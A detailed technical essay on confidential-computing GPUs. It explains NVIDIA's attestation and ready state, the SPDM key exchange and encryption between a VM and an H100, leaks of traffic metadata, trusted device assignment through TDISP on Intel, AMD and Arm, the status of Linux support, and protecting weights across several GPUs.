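A confidential GPU does not accept work until someone sets its ready state. This state is easy to mistake for proof of attestation, and the sources disagree about it. An administrator in the VM sets the state with the command `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`, and CENSUS had to do so after every reboot.

According to NVIDIA's deployment guide, the driver sets up the encrypted session and exchanges the keys as soon as it loads, and the user installs and runs the verifier later. Gu and colleagues also place key negotiation before attestation, and write that the user "can choose" to make the GPU ready after a successful result. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a different order, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. If that were correct, the GPU itself would enforce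 the check, and a careless guest couldn't skip it.

The GPU's ready state can block work, but it doesn't depend on the attestation verdict. Its two values, defined in NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*, mean only that the GPU accepts or does not accept client requests. The library function that sets the state, listed in NVIDIA's *Device Commands*, takes only `isAcceptingWork`, not a token or attestation result. NVIDIA's SDK leaves it to the user or the management software to call this function.

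The claim about session keys is therefore most likely a mistake. It comes from the background section of a performance study that did not measure attestation or audit any security property. The current SDK documentation makes no exception for Blackwell, so the difference between GPU generations doesn't explain the claim.

NVIDIA's operations guide is more accurate in linking the ready state to the result of attestation, but the driver only records the state and relies on other software to decide correctly when to set it. For example, Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs*, updated in July 2026, has administrators query the GPU's mode and then set the ready state after each reboot, with no attestation step between them. Someone who followed only those instructions would have a working GPU that nobody had attested.

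According to NVIDIA's deployment guide, the GPU's ready state is meant to prevent accidental use before the check is complete. This works well when a measured boot script sets the state only after the check succeeds, because the GPU stays blocked if the script crashes or never runs. It doesn't protect against an attacker with administrator rights in the guest, who can set the state with the same command. A remote owner also can't see the state, because the GPU's report doesn't include it.

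After attestation, administrators should not test the state by setting it back to 0. Doing so prevents the driver from loading, and the only remedy NVIDIA gives is to reset the whole VM.

### Choosing between them

Checking the GPU inside the guest reveals the least information. NRAS receives the full report, the GPU's identity, and the time and network address of each request. Intel's forwarding arrangement gives the report to two companies. A check inside the guest keeps the report private, but its certificate status requests still reveal to NVIDIA which GPU someone is checking, because each GPU has its own identity certificate. None of these arrangements exposes the weights or the users' prompts, since the GPU's report contains neither.

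Local checks are also less exposed to outages, particularly if the verifier stores manifests for a short time. An NRAS outage then doesn't affect them. If the GPU is checked only at boot, VMs that are already running continue through any outage, but a failed server can't be replaced until the services return. An owner who runs its own verifier must keep that available too.

The owner has to trust NVIDIA under any arrangement, because NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key and publishes the reference values, but the owner can avoid also relying on a vendor's verdict. For the CPU, CENSUS compared Intel's service with checking the quote directly against Intel's certificates, and found that the direct method took more work but did not require trust in another service. CENSUS warns that a client who accepts the service's token without comparing it with the original quote has moved the root of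 trust from the hardware to the service. CENSUS also found a bug during these tests and reported it to Intel, so the warning applies to honest mistakes as well as to malicious services. The same applies to NRAS. A token with `measres` set to "success" doesn't contain the 64 records behind it, so the owner can't repeat the comparison from the token alone.

An owner's own verifier is best for later audits because it can keep the report, certificates, manifests and status replies, so an auditor can repeat the check with different software or a stricter policy. A token from NRAS proves what NVIDIA concluded at the time, but the owner can't inspect the program that NVIDIA's servers were running. With a guest verifier, the owner can read the SDK's source code and use the CPU's measurement to confirm which build ran, but the GPU's report disappears with the VM unless the guest sends a copy out.

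For valuable model weights, it is safest to check the GPU in both places. The measured guest checks the GPU first and leaves it blocked if the check fails. The guest then sends the original evidence to the owner's verifier, which checks it against its own minimum versions before the key service releases any keys. A smaller company that doesn't want to maintain a verifier can use NRAS for the outside check, but it still has to measure the guest software that requests the token and makes the GPU ready.

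## How is the attested GPU tied to the encrypted link the VM uses?

A VM can hold a valid report from one GPU and send its data to another unless the key that signed the report is tied to the keys that encrypt the traffic. On Hopper GPUs, and on later ones that run without TDISP, an SPDM session between the driver in the guest and the GPU's firmware has to tie these keys together.

The driver opens this session before the GSP's resource manager starts because the CPU encrypts every later boot command it sends to the GPU and needs the keys first, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*. Gu and colleagues give the same order when they describe the GSP's duties, but their list of boot steps puts the key negotiation last. In both accounts, attestation comes afterwards, so the driver sets up an encrypted channel to a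 device that nobody has yet authenticated. The later check of the GPU's report protects the data only if it also covers the device at the other end of that channel.

### The handshake

SPDM can attest a device without encrypting anything. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers the company's network devices, lists commands for fetching certificates, challenging the device and collecting measurements, but none for exchanging keys. With a confidential GPU the driver also uses SPDM to agree on keys. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a 2024 source file from the company's open kernel driver, contains the main sequence:

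1. The driver and the GPU agree on a protocol version, capabilities and algorithms. The driver stops if the result differs from what it expects.
2. The driver fetches the GPU's certificates.
3. Each side creates a temporary Diffie-Hellman key pair and sends the public half along with a fresh random value. The GPU signs a hash of the conversation so far.
4. Each side proves that it has derived the same keys, which completes the session.
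5. The driver takes a master secret from the session and erases the SPDM library's copy. The code allows this only once.

SPDM also defines a separate challenge, in which the device signs a nonce to prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. The main session function in NVIDIA's file goes from the certificates to the key exchange without one. The signature in step 3 does the same job, because it covers fresh values from both sides. In simplified form,

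$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{GPU}}\big(H(\text{certificates},\ r_1,\ r_2,\ g^a,\ g^b)\big)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the random values, and $g^a$ and $g^b$ are the public halves of the temporary keys. Both sides can compute the shared secret $g^{ab}$, but someone who only watches the PCIe bus can't. Without the signature, the driver couldn't tell whether it shares the secret with the GPU or with something else, such as the host.

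The driver permits one Diffie-Hellman session and no sessions based on a pre-shared key. According to Nertney, the GPU refuses to start another session until a reset has wiped its memory, so the host can't open a new session to reach weights left on the GPU. The driver normally shuts down when no program is using the GPU and loses the session keys. The GPU then needs a reset before it can start another session, so NVIDIA tells users to run a background service that keeps the driver loaded. After any reset, the guest has a new session and should attest the GPU again.

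### What the 44 keys protect

The driver and the GPU each derive the working keys from the master secret. CENSUS identified the method as HKDF, a standard function that expands one secret into many independent keys:

$$K_j = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{master secret},\ \text{label}_j)$$

The label depends on the engine, the transfer direction and the purpose, so a message encrypted for one channel can't be decrypted on another. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100. CENSUS derives the same number from the layout of the driver's key store, which has 112 slots, most of them unused.

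| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP, the control processor | 6 | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults from GPU to VM (2) |
| SEC2, the secure processor | 6 | Data and commands from applications (2), from kernel drivers (2), and for erasing GPU memory (2) |
| Copy engines, which move bulk data | 32 | Eight engines, each with separate keys for the two directions and for applications and kernel drivers |

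All six SEC2 keys protect traffic to the GPU. SEC2 can decrypt data and verify signatures but cannot encrypt, so it has no key for its replies. The total number of keys also depends on the driver version, because earlier drivers used the same key to sign memory-erasing commands and for other kernel work.

The model weights should be encrypted with the copy engines' keys in transit. Software in the VM encrypts a block of weights and puts the ciphertext in the bounce buffer. A copy engine fetches it, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the protected region of GPU memory. Results take the reverse path. The GPU's cores may use only the protected region, so a program running on them can't write plaintext into memory that the host can read.

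Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, name the cipher as AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. For message number $i$ it produces a ciphertext $c_i$ and an authentication tag $t_i$:

$$(c_i,\ t_i) = \text{AES-GCM}_{K}(IV_i,\ p_i)$$

The plaintext is $p_i$, and $IV_i$ is a 96-bit value that changes with every message. The receiver keeps its own count and ignores any value the sender supplies. If the host replays message 7 when the receiver expects message 12, the tag doesn't match and decryption fails. The software replaces the key before the IVs run out.

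This protection slows data transfer because the CPU has to do part of the encryption. Nertney put the limit at about 4 GB per second in the early release. At that rate, filling an H100's 80 GB of memory takes about 20 seconds.

### Does one identity stand behind the session and the report?

This encryption protects the weights only if the attested GPU holds the other copy of the keys. That depends on which key signed the handshake and whether anyone checked it.

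The driver does not check that the attested GPU is the one on the link when the session opens. NVIDIA's source file replaces the SPDM library's certificate check with a function that returns "true" for every certificate chain. According to a comment in the file, the verifier is responsible for checking the chain, and the replacement avoids compatibility problems with the library. The library still has to check the handshake signature, but it uses the public key in whatever certificate it received. On its own, a valid signature proves only that the other party holds the private key for that certificate, which the host could have created itself.

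Postponing the check can be safe if the driver later gives the verifier the same certificate chain that it used in the handshake, and the GPU signs its report with the same key. The verifier then follows the chain to NVIDIA's root, which authenticates the session as well as the report. A host that had inserted itself with its own certificate would fail this check, and one that had passed along the real GPU's certificate would have failed earlier because it couldn't sign the handshake.

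NVIDIA's driver stores the GPU's attestation certificates in the same data structure as the session. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer says that the driver also requests the signed report through SPDM from the GSP, the processor with which it negotiated the session keys. The simplest reading of this evidence is that one attestation key signs both the session and the report.

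These sources do not settle the matter, though. SPDM lets a device keep several certificate chains in numbered slots, each with its own key. NVIDIA's driver uses the default slot for the session but fetches certificates through a routine specific to each GPU generation, so the driver file shared across generations doesn't show whether the chain kept for attestation came from that slot. Gu and colleagues traced the certificates and the session keys but don't name the key that signs the handshake. Nertney describes the key exchange and the report as the two parts of setting up a secure session but mentions no step that compares them. In the forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, a developer asked how the encryption engines work and was told that NVIDIA does not document them further.

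The possible answers differ in strength:

- If the attestation key signs the handshake, the session is tied to both the chip and its firmware, because the GPU derives that key partly from its firmware measurements.
- If the permanent device identity key signs it, the session is tied to the chip alone. The verifier would have to confirm that the report's certificate chain contains the same identity certificate.
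- If the GPU uses some other key, the link depends on a certificate that the normal attestation process may never examine.

SPDM can also cover the firmware by adding a summary of the measurements to the signed key exchange. NVIDIA's driver does not request this summary, so the handshake can depend on the firmware only through the choice of signing key.

The verifier doesn't explicitly compare the session's key with the report's either. Neither Nertney's steps for NRAS nor Gu and colleagues' account of a verifier inside the guest includes such a comparison, and none of the claims in NVIDIA's published list refers to a session. If the session and the report share a key, the verifier's ordinary certificate check covers both. Otherwise, the published checks don't tie the attested GPU to the session. A researcher with an H100 could find out whether the key is shared by modifying the driver to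 record the certificate from the handshake and comparing it with the one that verifies the report.

### What the guest knows and the owner doesn't

The guest is well placed to make this comparison because its driver took part in the handshake, holds the session keys, and has access to the certificate used. If a verifier in the same VM confirms that this certificate belongs to the attested GPU, that establishes that the guest's data goes to that GPU.

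The owner receives only the GPU's report and the CPU's report. The GPU's report has no known field for the session, and the CPU doesn't take part in the handshake, so the owner has to rely on the guest's claim that it is using the GPU it checked. As with the guest's other checks, the owner can trust this claim only if the CPU's measurement covers the driver and the code that makes the comparison.

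Adding a hash of the handshake to the GPU's report would reduce how much the owner has to assume. The GPU's firmware would compute $h = H(\text{handshake messages})$ for its current session and sign it together with the measurements:

$$\text{GPU report} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{AK}}(\text{nonce},\ \text{measurements},\ h)$$

The guest would compute the same hash from its own record of the SPDM handshake and include it in the data it hashes into the CPU's report data. The owner could then compare the guest's hash with the GPU's. If the host had placed itself between the guest and the GPU, they would have taken part in different handshakes, and the hashes would differ. An auditor could repeat the comparison months later from the stored reports. NVIDIA's driver already sets aside a buffer for recording the SPDM messages, so the guest would need little extra work.

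The GPU's own firmware has to supply $h$. The guest can't get the same effect by putting $h$ in the nonce it sends to the GPU, because the GPU signs any nonce it receives. The real GPU would therefore sign even the hash of a session in which it had no part.

This design would still rely on measured software in the guest. A dishonest guest could copy $h$ from an honest one, or follow the protocol correctly and then give the host its session keys. The improvement is that an honest driver would only have to report which handshake it took part in, and the owner could make the comparison.

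### How well the link protects the traffic

A session with the right GPU is useful only if all the sensitive traffic goes through it. To test this, Gu and colleagues followed the traffic through NVIDIA's drivers and also examined the shared memory from outside the VM. They found six kinds of traffic, or data paths:

| Data path | What the link protects | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
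| Driver commands to the GSP | The contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, message headers and counts |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | The fault details | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU | Page data and most commands | SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals |
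| Erasing GPU memory | The commands against alteration, by signatures | The text of the commands and the completion signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on the GPU | Not fully known | Not fully known |

To study the driver commands, Gu and colleagues recorded the calls and matched them against 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. The encryption covered each command's contents but left the headers around it readable. For longer messages, the count in the header was enough to infer the command type with high accuracy. The host can also change the queue positions, and they conclude that it may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They present this as a partial loss of integrity, since the host still can't write a valid command of its own.

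The timing result came from 4,394 transfers over the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Someone watching the command channel could tell large transfers from small ones without learning what they contained.

The exposed completion signals are semaphores, small values in shared memory that signal to the driver when the GPU has finished a job. Nertney wrote in 2023 that the system encrypts synchronization signals to prevent side-channel attacks. That is true of the copy engines' signals on the unified-memory path, but not of SEC2's, as one would expect since SEC2 has no key for its replies. The host can't alter the driver's signed command to SEC2 to erase memory, but it may be able to fake the signal that the work is complete.

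The CUDA row is the least certain, and it matters most to a model owner because CUDA carries the weights. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA's main driver, which is closed-source, obtain the session keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and use them in calls to an encryption library. They could not confirm that the driver encrypts everything it should, and they describe their account of the rest as reasoned speculation. NVIDIA is unlikely to have protected minor driver traffic and left the weights exposed, but this evidence doesn't rule out smaller leaks around them.

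None of the six results breaks the tie between the VM and the GPU. The host gains no session key and can't decrypt the payloads or move the session to another device. But the tie protects the contents of messages better than their order and timing, so some signals the driver receives may not come from the attested GPU. The encrypted link may also reveal the pattern of work, such as when requests arrive or how large they are.

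Gu and colleagues reported the findings to NVIDIA's product security team and recommended encrypting the remaining metadata and making command timing more uniform. Their 2026 conference slides list the same exposures and mention no reply or fix from NVIDIA. The tests used driver versions 550 and 570, so later releases may behave differently. If NVIDIA fixes these weaknesses, owners will need to raise the minimum GPU firmware version they accept and use the CPU's measurement to require a newer driver in the VM.

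## What does trusted device assignment over PCIe change?

Trusted device assignment moves the encrypted session from the guest's driver into the CPU's security firmware and moves the encryption into the PCIe hardware. The standard for it is TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), which the industry group PCI-SIG released in 2022. With TDISP, a guest can examine a device and then let it read and write the VM's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer.

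### Two security managers and an encrypted link

TDISP assigns devices in units called TEE device interfaces (TDIs). A TDI can be a whole card or one of several virtual devices that a card presents, so a host can divide a network card among several VMs. In the model owner's case, one VM uses one whole GPU, so the GPU is the TDI.

Each end of the PCIe link has a security manager. On the CPU side, the TEE security manager (TSM) protects the VM from the host. Intel gives this role to the TDX module, the trusted software that manages TDX VMs, and AMD gives it to the Secure Processor. On the card, the device security manager (DSM) locks the interface's settings, tracks its state and answers the TSM's requests. The hypervisor still allocates the hardware and starts each step, but it can't do either manager's work.

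The two managers communicate through an SPDM session, using the same protocol as NVIDIA's driver does with an H100. They have no direct connection, so their messages pass through the host. A card that supports TDISP has a mailbox among its PCI configuration registers, which the standard calls Data Object Exchange (DOE), and host software controls those registers. In SEV-TIO, AMD's version of trusted device assignment, the Secure Processor writes a request, the host copies it into the mailbox, and the host brings back the card's response (AMD, 2023). This repeats until the Secure Processor reports that the command is complete. The host doesn't need to interpret the messages, and once the managers have agreed on keys, it can't read the messages or change them unnoticed, though it can fail to deliver them.

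The SPDM session carries only control messages, so TDISP relies on IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) to protect the data. Hardware in the CPU's PCIe port and in the card encrypts and authenticates the packets. TDX Connect, Intel's counterpart to SEV-TIO, uses only the end-to-end form of IDE, so PCIe switches between the CPU and the card forward ciphertext and never hold a key. According to Intel's architecture specification (2025), the TDX module generates six random 256-bit keys, one for each direction in each of three classes of PCIe packet. It writes them into the CPU's port and sends copies to the card over the SPDM session.

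Even with an encrypted link, the IOMMU has to control which memory the card can access. The IOMMU is the unit in the CPU that translates and checks the addresses in a device's memory requests. An interface running under TDISP sets the T bit in the requests it sends over the encrypted link. For requests with $T = 1$, the IOMMU on an Intel machine uses a separate set of translation tables that only the TDX module can write. Requests without the bit set go through the hypervisor's tables and can't reach private memory. AMD gets the same effect with a table that records which VM owns each interface. The Secure Processor fills in this table, and the hypervisor can't write to it.

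### One assignment, step by step

If the rented server has a TDX processor and a GPU that supports TDISP, trusted device assignment follows the sequence in Intel's architecture specification. Intel's draft specification of the calls between guest and hypervisor (Intel, 2026) adds detail.

1. The host asks the TDX module to connect to the card. Through the mailbox, the module negotiates versions and algorithms, fetches the card's certificates, exchanges keys and requests signed measurements. It combines the results in one record, stores the record's SHA-384 digest, and gives the record to the host.
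2. The module generates the IDE keys and programs them at both ends of the link.
3. The host attaches the GPU to the VM as an ordinary, untrusted device. The guest finds that the GPU supports TDISP and asks the host to bind it to the VM.
4. The host has the module generate a lock request, which it delivers to the card. The DSM checks that the interface meets the security requirements and freezes its settings. The guest confirms the new state with the module instead of relying on the host.
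5. The host maps the GPU's control registers into the VM, and the VM's private memory for the GPU. Both mappings start as "pending", so neither works yet.
6. The host gives the guest the record from step 1 and the interface report, in which the DSM lists the locked settings. The guest hashes both, and the module compares the hashes with its own.
7. The guest checks the certificates, measurements and settings against its policy. If they pass, it accepts the two mappings, which then become active. If they fail, it leaves the mappings pending, and the GPU never reaches the VM's private memory.
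8. The guest tells the module that it is ready and asks the host to start the interface. The module generates the start message, the host delivers it, and the guest confirms with the module that the interface is running.

The host takes part in almost every step because it manages the machine for all its tenants. It can refuse or stall at any point, and it can take the GPU away later, but denial of service is outside the threat model. It can't forge a lock or start message, because these messages travel inside the SPDM session, whose keys it doesn't have.

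The VM reaches the GPU's registers through ranges of memory addresses, and the hypervisor controls what each range maps to. According to AMD, the interface report in step 6 helps the guest detect ranges that the hypervisor has mapped in the wrong order, with gaps, or to a different device. Without this check, a malicious hypervisor could cause the guest to write a command or an address meant for the GPU to another device.

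### The four states

The DSM keeps each interface in one of four states:

| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Unlocked | The host can configure the interface freely. A VM can use it as an untrusted device, but it can't reach private memory. |
| Locked | The card holds its security settings fixed while the guest examines the evidence. The interface can't read or write the VM's memory yet. |
| Running | The guest has accepted the interface, which can now exchange private data with the VM. The settings stay fixed. |
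| Error | The interface must not reveal the VM's data, and it rejects memory requests from the VM. |

An interface normally goes from unlocked to locked to running, and returns to unlocked when the host unbinds it. If someone changes a security setting while the interface is locked or running, the card moves the interface to the error state, unless the card has already made that setting read-only. AMD gives the example of changing the base address registers, which determine where the device's registers appear in the machine's address space. Card makers can add other triggers for the error state.

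A GPU can leave the error state only by returning to the unlocked state, and it must erase the VM's private data first. A hostile host that forces a GPU into the error state during a job therefore gains only the interruption. The VM then has to request the GPU again, repeat its checks and reload the weights.

Intel lets each card maker decide how a guest finds out about an error, but it says that a guest that asks the host to unbind a device should read the interface's state from the TDX module before reusing the memory it had shared with that device. If the host only pretended to unbind the GPU, the GPU could still access a buffer that the guest considers free.

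### How the guest knows whose evidence it has

The evidence in step 6 comes from the host, so the guest has to rule out that the host took it from another card. If $d$ is the digest that the TDX module stored when it connected to the card, the test is

$$\mathrm{SHA384}(\text{record supplied by the host}) = d$$

Suppose the VM's GPU, A, has outdated firmware, and another GPU in the server, B, has the current version. If the host passes on B's record, the record's hash doesn't match the digest from the connection to A, and the module reports the mismatch. To make them match, the host would have to let the module connect to B, but then B would also receive the link keys, and the VM's data would go to B.

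A match proves only that the host passed on the record unaltered, so a fake card's record would match too. As with an H100, the guest must still check the certificate chain against the manufacturer's root, either with a root certificate it already holds or by asking a remote party it trusts. Intel's *Device Attestation Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2023) also lets the host supply extra root certificates, which must then go into one of the VM's measurement registers so that a remote verifier can see that the list has changed.

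The VM's owner decides how strict the rest of the check should be. Intel's strictest sample policy requires every measurement to match a reference value, while the loosest accepts any device whose certificate leads to an approved root, without checking its firmware.

The evidence may also be old. The card signs its measurements when the host connects it, which could be weeks before the VM starts, and the host can give the same record to one VM after another. To get fresh evidence, the guest sends a 32-byte nonce, and the card signs new measurements together with it. According to Intel's 2026 draft, the TDX module does not then update its stored digest. The guest has to check the new signature itself and confirm that the device certificate matches the one in the original record, which the digest covers. Without that comparison, the host could answer the nonce with a different genuine GPU.

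Some cards can install new firmware without a reset, even while a VM is using them. TDISP's lock request has a flag that forbids this for as long as the interface is locked or running. The host decides whether to set the flag, but the interface report includes it, so the guest can refuse the device if it isn't set. If the guest allows updates, Intel requires the card to report a security version number for its firmware and to reject any update with a lower number. Intel permits updates because detaching a device, such as a network card, causes delays. A model owner with one GPU can usually tolerate a restart, so it makes sense to insist on the flag. Without it, the measurements the guest checked may describe firmware that the host has since replaced.

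### Compared with a session run by the driver

It is unclear from public sources whether the H100 signs the handshake and its report with the same key. TDX Connect is designed so that the guest doesn't have to match the results of two separate procedures. The module that performs the handshake also collects the certificates and measurements, and it stores one digest over all of them together with the session's identifier and algorithms.

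The guest's driver also no longer holds the link keys. An attacker who breaks into the VM can still read the data there, but can't extract the keys and give them to someone who has been recording bus traffic.

TDISP also lets a device interface access private memory only if the guest has accepted that interface, whereas only encryption protects a bounce buffer. The TDX module lets only one VM own an interface at a time. Before the host can assign the interface to another VM, the module makes sure that the host has removed every mapping from the first VM and cleared the old address translations from the IOMMU's caches.

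Fewer details should also leak, such as the headers, queue positions and completion signals that Gu and colleagues found exposed on the H100. IDE hardware protects the interface's traffic whichever engine or program produced it, and the queues and signals can move into private memory, where the host can't read or fake them. That would remove most of the exposures Gu and colleagues listed, but confirming it would require repeating their tests on a GPU with TDISP. Encryption doesn't hide timing, so someone watching the bus could still tell when the GPU is busy.

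Trusted device assignment requires the VM to trust the GPU with access to its private memory. A GPU behind a bounce buffer has no such access. On TDX, as Intel describes it, an accepted device uses the VM's own private page table, so a flaw in the GPU's firmware could expose anything in the VM, including disk keys and other data unrelated to the model. AMD lets the guest supply page tables for the device and choose its privilege level, so the guest can narrow the device's access. In both cases, enforcing a minimum GPU firmware version matters more than it does with an H100.

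### What a remote owner still can't see

The guest can rely on the digest comparison, but the owner cannot, because the TSM responds to a call from inside the VM. Neither Intel's nor AMD's description includes a signed statement that outsiders could use to verify that a particular VM has accepted a particular GPU.

The guest can forward the card's own evidence. Intel keeps the complete signed transcript of the measurement exchange, not just the measurements, partly so that a remote verifier can check the signature without trusting the path in between. A guest could also use the owner's nonce when it asks for fresh measurements. As with two separate reports, this would prove a good GPU exists, but the claim that it is the VM's GPU would still come from the guest.

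Intel's white paper on device attestation describes a way to include the claim in the CPU's evidence. After a successful check, the guest or the TSM adds the matching root certificate, and optionally the device's own certificate, to a measurement register, with an entry in the event log. The TDX quote then covers the added certificates. The owner can learn from the root certificate which manufacturer the guest accepted, but needs the device certificate to identify the card.

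Such a register can only accumulate entries, so an entry remains after the host takes the GPU away. A quote from Friday may show that the VM accepted a GPU on Monday, but not that the VM still has it. To account for a GPU removed in between, the measured software would also have to record removals, or stop the workload when the interface leaves the running state.

AMD's white paper describes no entry for devices in the SEV-SNP report, so the guest would have to hash the device's certificate and measurements into the report data. On both platforms, the owner still depends on measured guest software to make the check. TDISP only reduces what this software has to get right, because the TSM and the hardware now handle session keys and encryption.

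### Intel, AMD and Arm side by side

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also supports device assignment through TDISP. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025), a request to merge the first Linux code for these features, divides the three designs by where the TSM runs. AMD's TSM is firmware on a separate coprocessor, while Intel's and Arm's are software in a protected mode of the main CPU. Arm calls this software the Realm Management Monitor (RMM). *coco/TSM* (K.V, 2026), a set of proposed Linux patches, shows most clearly what an Arm guest checks.

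| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of the SPDM session keys | TDX module | Secure Processor | RMM |
| Source of the guest's evidence | Host, with digests in the TDX module | Secure Processor | Host, with digests from the RMM |
| What the guest checks | Certificates, measurements, interface report | Certificates, measurements, interface report | Certificates, negotiated protocol settings, measurements, interface report |
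| Devices in the CPU's report | Only if the guest or the TSM adds them to a register | None described by AMD | None described in K.V's patches |

The differences matter more to the people who write the guest's software than to the owner of the weights. In each design, the host carries the messages without holding the keys, and the guest makes the final decision. The owner has to trust the CPU maker's TSM, but it already does so when it accepts the CPU's report.

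Intel's design has changed the most. In the March 2023 version of the specification, a separate trusted VM, called the provisioning agent, managed SPDM sessions. By June 2025 the TDX module managed them itself, so the guest no longer depended on an additional VM. Intel is still collecting comments on a further revision, a September 2026 specification for a "simplified" TDX Connect architecture listed on its documentation page. Software written against the 2025 calls may therefore need changes.

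### What works in December 2026

Linux needs new host code to relay the messages and set up the link, and new guest code to lock, check and accept the device. Linus Torvalds merged the host code for version 6.19 on 6 December 2025, according to the *History log of /linux/drivers/pci/tsm.c*. It contains a framework shared by the CPU makers and link encryption for AMD's SEV-TIO. With a suitable card, that kernel can encrypt the PCIe link, but it can't yet give a confidential VM a trusted device.

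Link encryption alone can stop someone who taps the bus, but it doesn't protect the VM from the host. Williams explains that a Linux driver could run the same protocol, and that the only reason to have a TSM install the keys is to let a confidential VM ask the TSM later whether it can certify the device. Keys from the host's kernel would be useless for that, since the VM doesn't trust the host. Most CPU designs also don't document a way for an operating system to put keys into the PCIe port.

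The rest has moved more slowly. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, lists the work on Linux in four phases:

1. link encryption in the host,
2. locking and accepting a device in the guest,
3. secure access to private memory and device registers,
4. device attestation with certificates and measurements.

Kardashevskiy's patches from February 2026 cover the second phase for SEV-SNP guests. An administrator in the VM locks the device with one command and accepts it with another. Certificates and measurements belong to the last phase, so a guest with only these patches can accept a device even though the kernel has no standard way to examine the device's identity. The patches are therefore sufficient for development but not for releasing a key.

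K.V's April 2026 patches for Arm, posted as a request for comments, include the check. They compare the host's copies of the evidence with the RMM's digests and enable the device's memory access only after attestation succeeds. They also stop accepted devices from using the kernel's bounce buffers, so private data doesn't end up in shared memory by accident.

Intel's host code came later than AMD's. In March, Xu (2026, *PCI/TSM*) posted patches for link encryption with TDX Connect, aiming for Linux 7.1, a schedule Xu called "quite aggressive". One building block, a virtual device through which the kernel manages the TDX module, entered the kernel's x86 development branch in May (Gao, 2026, *coco/tdx-host*). In July, developers were still adding tests for retrieving device evidence to a separate branch for the second phase, listed in the shared repository (*pub/scm/linux/kernel/git/devsec/tsm.git*).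 At that point, anyone who wanted the complete path had to build a kernel from development code or use a cloud provider's own software.

At its Ignite conference on 18 November 2026, Microsoft demonstrated TDISP on real hardware with Azure Boost, which handles network and storage traffic outside the main CPU. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* (2026) credits Intel's sixth-generation Xeon processors with making this possible and reports up to 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth without bounce buffers. That is 50 GB per second, about twelve times the 4 GB per second that Nertney gave as the limit for encrypted transfers to an H100 in the early release. The two figures come from different devices and years, so they give only a rough idea of what a GPU might gain. Microsoft does not say when customers can use the feature.

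Microsoft states that the demonstrated system binds the device's configuration and access policies to the VM's launch measurement, but gives no further detail on how the binding works. If so, an owner outside the VM could use the CPU's report to confirm which rules the VM applies to its devices, just as they can confirm a measured GPU policy. The report would not identify the device that passed, because the launch measurement is complete before the guest accepts any device.

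AMD's 2023 white paper presents SEV-TIO as a design and names no processor model. Kardashevskiy mentions testing the guest patches with more than one device, so AMD's developers evidently have hardware to run them on.

There is less evidence for GPUs. One day before the Azure Boost post, Microsoft announced a preview of confidential computing on Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's platform after Blackwell. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) lists PCIe IDE among the encrypted links, so link encryption has reached a GPU platform. But the customer rents the whole machine without a Microsoft hypervisor and has to trust its own host operating system. TDISP was designed for situations where an untrusted host sits between a VM and its GPU. There is no such host here, and the post doesn't mention TDISP.

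Neither of Microsoft's announcements shows a GPU that a TDX or SEV-SNP VM has accepted through TDISP. Anyone who rents a confidential VM with an NVIDIA GPU should therefore assume that the driver's session protects the data, unless the provider can show otherwise. On a machine with TDX Connect, the guest can check by querying the TDX module for the state of the GPU's interface. If the VM hasn't bound the GPU through TDISP, the module returns an error specific to that condition.

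## What changes when one VM uses several GPUs?

An attestation report and an encrypted session each cover one GPU, but the largest models don't fit on one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports results for a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, run on eight B200s. At about one byte per parameter, the weights alone would nearly fill five H100s with 80 GB each, or need three B200s with 183 GB of usable memory each.

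A common way to split a model is tensor parallelism, in which every GPU holds a slice of each layer's weights. For eight GPUs, one step of a layer looks like this in simplified form:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{8} W_k x_k$$

GPU $k$ holds the slice $W_k$ and computes one term of the sum $y$ from its part of the input, $x_k$. Every GPU needs the whole sum before it can continue, so the GPUs exchange partial results at every layer. Models made of many "expert" subnetworks can also use expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different GPUs and sends each token's intermediate results to the GPUs with the experts that token needs.

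This traffic bypasses the VM and travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. On larger boards, it also passes through switch chips called NVSwitches. The intermediate results depend on both the users' prompts and the weights, so the owner now has to consider who could read or change them in transit.

### Three ways to attach the GPUs

In the first releases for Hopper, a confidential VM could have only one GPU. In this setup, the VM encrypts its PCIe traffic to and from the GPU and doesn't use NVLink, so the GPU is the only device besides the CPU that has to attest.

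Using several GPUs in this mode would require the sending GPU to encrypt all data before it crossed NVLink. In the process Gu and colleagues describe, each pair of GPUs needs its own keys, so eight GPUs need keys for 28 pairs. The sender puts ciphertext in a small unprotected part of GPU memory, and the receiver copies it and decrypts it into its protected region. Sending data through the copy engines this way adds delay and can slow some workloads, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its multi-GPU verifier.

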